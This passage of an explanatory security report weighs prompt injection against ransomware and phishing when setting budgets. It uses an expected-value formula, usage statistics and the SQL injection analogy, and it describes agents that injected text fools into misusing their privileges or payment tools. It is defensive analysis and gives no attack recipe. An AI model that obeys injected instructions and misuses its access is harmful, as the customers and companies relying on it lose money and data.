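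Some attacks on AI systems don't require fooling a model. Verizon describes a recent campaign in which attackers obtained access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce, and used them to take customers' data. An attacker who stole the tokens that connect a bank's assistant to its payment system could do the same. Ordinary security work, such as replacing old tokens and limiting what each one permits, would reduce both this risk and the risk from injection.

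#### Why the commonest threat isn't always the best place to spend

A company deciding what to do next should consider how much harm a measure would prevent as well as how large the threat is. If *p* is the yearly chance of a type of incident, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of the risk that a measure removes and *c* is what the measure costs each year, its expected net benefit is

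*p* × *L* × *r* − *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has a 10% chance of a ransomware attack each year and a 1% chance of a serious prompt injection, and that either would cost $5 million. Because the bank already has good backups, spending another $40,000 on protection would remove only a tenth of the ransomware risk. That would prevent an expected loss of $50,000, for a net benefit of $10,000. Requiring customers to confirm new payees outside the assistant would cost $10,000 and remove 80% of the injection risk. That would prevent an expected loss of $40,000, for a net benefit of $30,000.

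The bank should make the change to its assistant first, even though ransomware is ten times as likely. The order would change if the bank had no backups, or if the injection defense were an expensive detector that determined attackers could get past.

### Who is exposed

Almost every organisation has email and files, and so has to worry about phishing and ransomware. Indirect injection requires an AI system that reads text from outsiders. To do serious damage, it usually also requires that the system have private data, useful tools or a user who trusts its answers. A small clinic that uses no AI has no reason to spend money defending against indirect injection.

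Fewer organisations can now be sure they are in this position. Verizon found that 45% of employees used AI services on company devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. About two-thirds of users had accounts that didn't belong to the company. At the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions.

These numbers count everyone who uses AI, whether or not they have given it dangerous access. An employee who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot for translation faces little risk from injection. The risk is greater if she installs an extension that can read her email and act on websites, as the flaw in Claude for Chrome showed. The security team can't limit what the extension does if the company doesn't know she has installed it.

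AI systems also read a growing number of web pages on their users' behalf. Verizon separates bots that collect pages to train models from bots that fetch a page because a user or agent needs it. Traffic from the second kind grew by 4% a month between May and December 2025, which would be about 60% a year if it continued. As this traffic grows, an injection already on a web page can reach more victims, even if nobody plants new ones.

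Agents add another kind of exposure because each needs its own account or access key to use a company's systems. IBM found that fewer than half of organisations were actively securing such non-human accounts. Some agents have elevated privileges, and an attacker who fools one doesn't need a separate step to obtain those privileges.

### How much weight expert opinion deserves

OWASP put prompt injection first in both its 2025 and 2026 lists. This is good evidence that specialists consider it the most serious risk to applications built on language models, but not that it is more urgent than ransomware or phishing, because the lists cover only LLM applications. A bank should probably start with OWASP's list when securing a new assistant, but it needs a different one to divide its whole security budget.

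David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of breaches, better tools and habits made the flaw rare. David C warns that if developers put generative AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection, "a similar wave of breaches may follow."

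This forecast is conditional and gives no date or probability. The rapid growth in AI use makes it more plausible, since SQL injection became a major problem only after many websites had adopted databases. That history also suggests that a low number of early incidents shouldn't reassure anyone very much, because someone who looked only at breach records in the late 1990s could have dismissed SQL injection too.

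A wave of prompt injections could be smaller than the SQL injection wave but last longer. Website owners had to fix SQL injection in their own code, one site at a time, whereas Microsoft can change Copilot for all its customers at once, and a better model improves many applications. But the SQL injection wave ended after developers adopted a complete fix, and today's language models don't have one.

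Company surveys reflect concern about a threat more than the threat itself. In May 2026, researchers contacted the organisations in IBM's study again, and 456 responded. After learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cybersecurity, 85% planned to spend more on security, compared with 64% in the original study who planned to do so after a breach. The two groups weren't identical, but the result suggests that news about AI can influence security budgets at least as much as experiencing a breach does.

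The worry in that survey was also about criminals who use AI to attack, which a company could address without doing anything about injection. Proofpoint has said that criminals moved toward attacking AI systems less than many security leaders expected. Executives' fears are therefore a poor guide to how often injections happen, though they may help explain why so many products are marketed as protection.

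### The case for equal urgency

The best argument for treating injection as equally urgent is that reliable statistics may arrive only after a company has connected its assistant to email, customer records and payments, and built its daily work around those connections. Investigators must first learn to recognise these attacks, victims must report them and someone must count them. Removing the connections at that point will cost much more than leaving them out would have.

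Many companies are making these choices now. The bank's developers can decide this month whether the assistant may pay a new payee without a separate confirmation. If they allow it and customers come to expect it, adding a confirmation later will annoy people and may require a redesign. Ransomware is a larger threat, but delaying another improvement to the bank's backups by a month doesn't usually make it harder to carry out.

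A successful injection could also spread unusually fast, because many customers' assistants may run on the same model. Past losses can't reflect a risk like this until a large attack has succeeded.

This argument is convincing for organisations deploying agents with real access. It is much weaker for those that use AI only to draft text, because they make few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

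### The case for putting the older threats first

The opposing argument is that ransomware and phishing have known victims. Ransomware has closed factories and emptied shops, and phishing is the first step in a fifth of financial and government breaches. The evidence for injection consists of convincing demonstrations, a few crude attempts on the web and an average loss from an unknown number of unnamed companies. A security team that moves staff from patching to injection detectors is therefore giving up a well-documented benefit for an uncertain one.

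Criminals also have little reason to change methods while the old ones work. An attacker can buy an ordinary account on a company's network for about $700, or use a vulnerability that the company has left open for weeks. Prompt injection is much more trouble, because the attacker has to reach the right assistant, fool the current model and find a useful tool. Criminals could switch quickly if companies improved their older defences or gave their agents much more power, but neither has happened widely enough to show up in the breach data.

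Much of the protection against injection is ordinary security work. A company that gives each account and agent only the access it needs limits the damage from phishing, privilege escalation and injection. It can justify that work by the older threats alone, even if it doesn't know how common injection is.

This is the stronger argument for most security budgets today. The point about timing still holds, though, because someone has to choose an agent's permissions before deploying it, and that choice often costs little. A bank about to launch a payment assistant should therefore settle the assistant's permissions before launch, even if it still has many patches to install. A bank with no such assistant should start with the patches.
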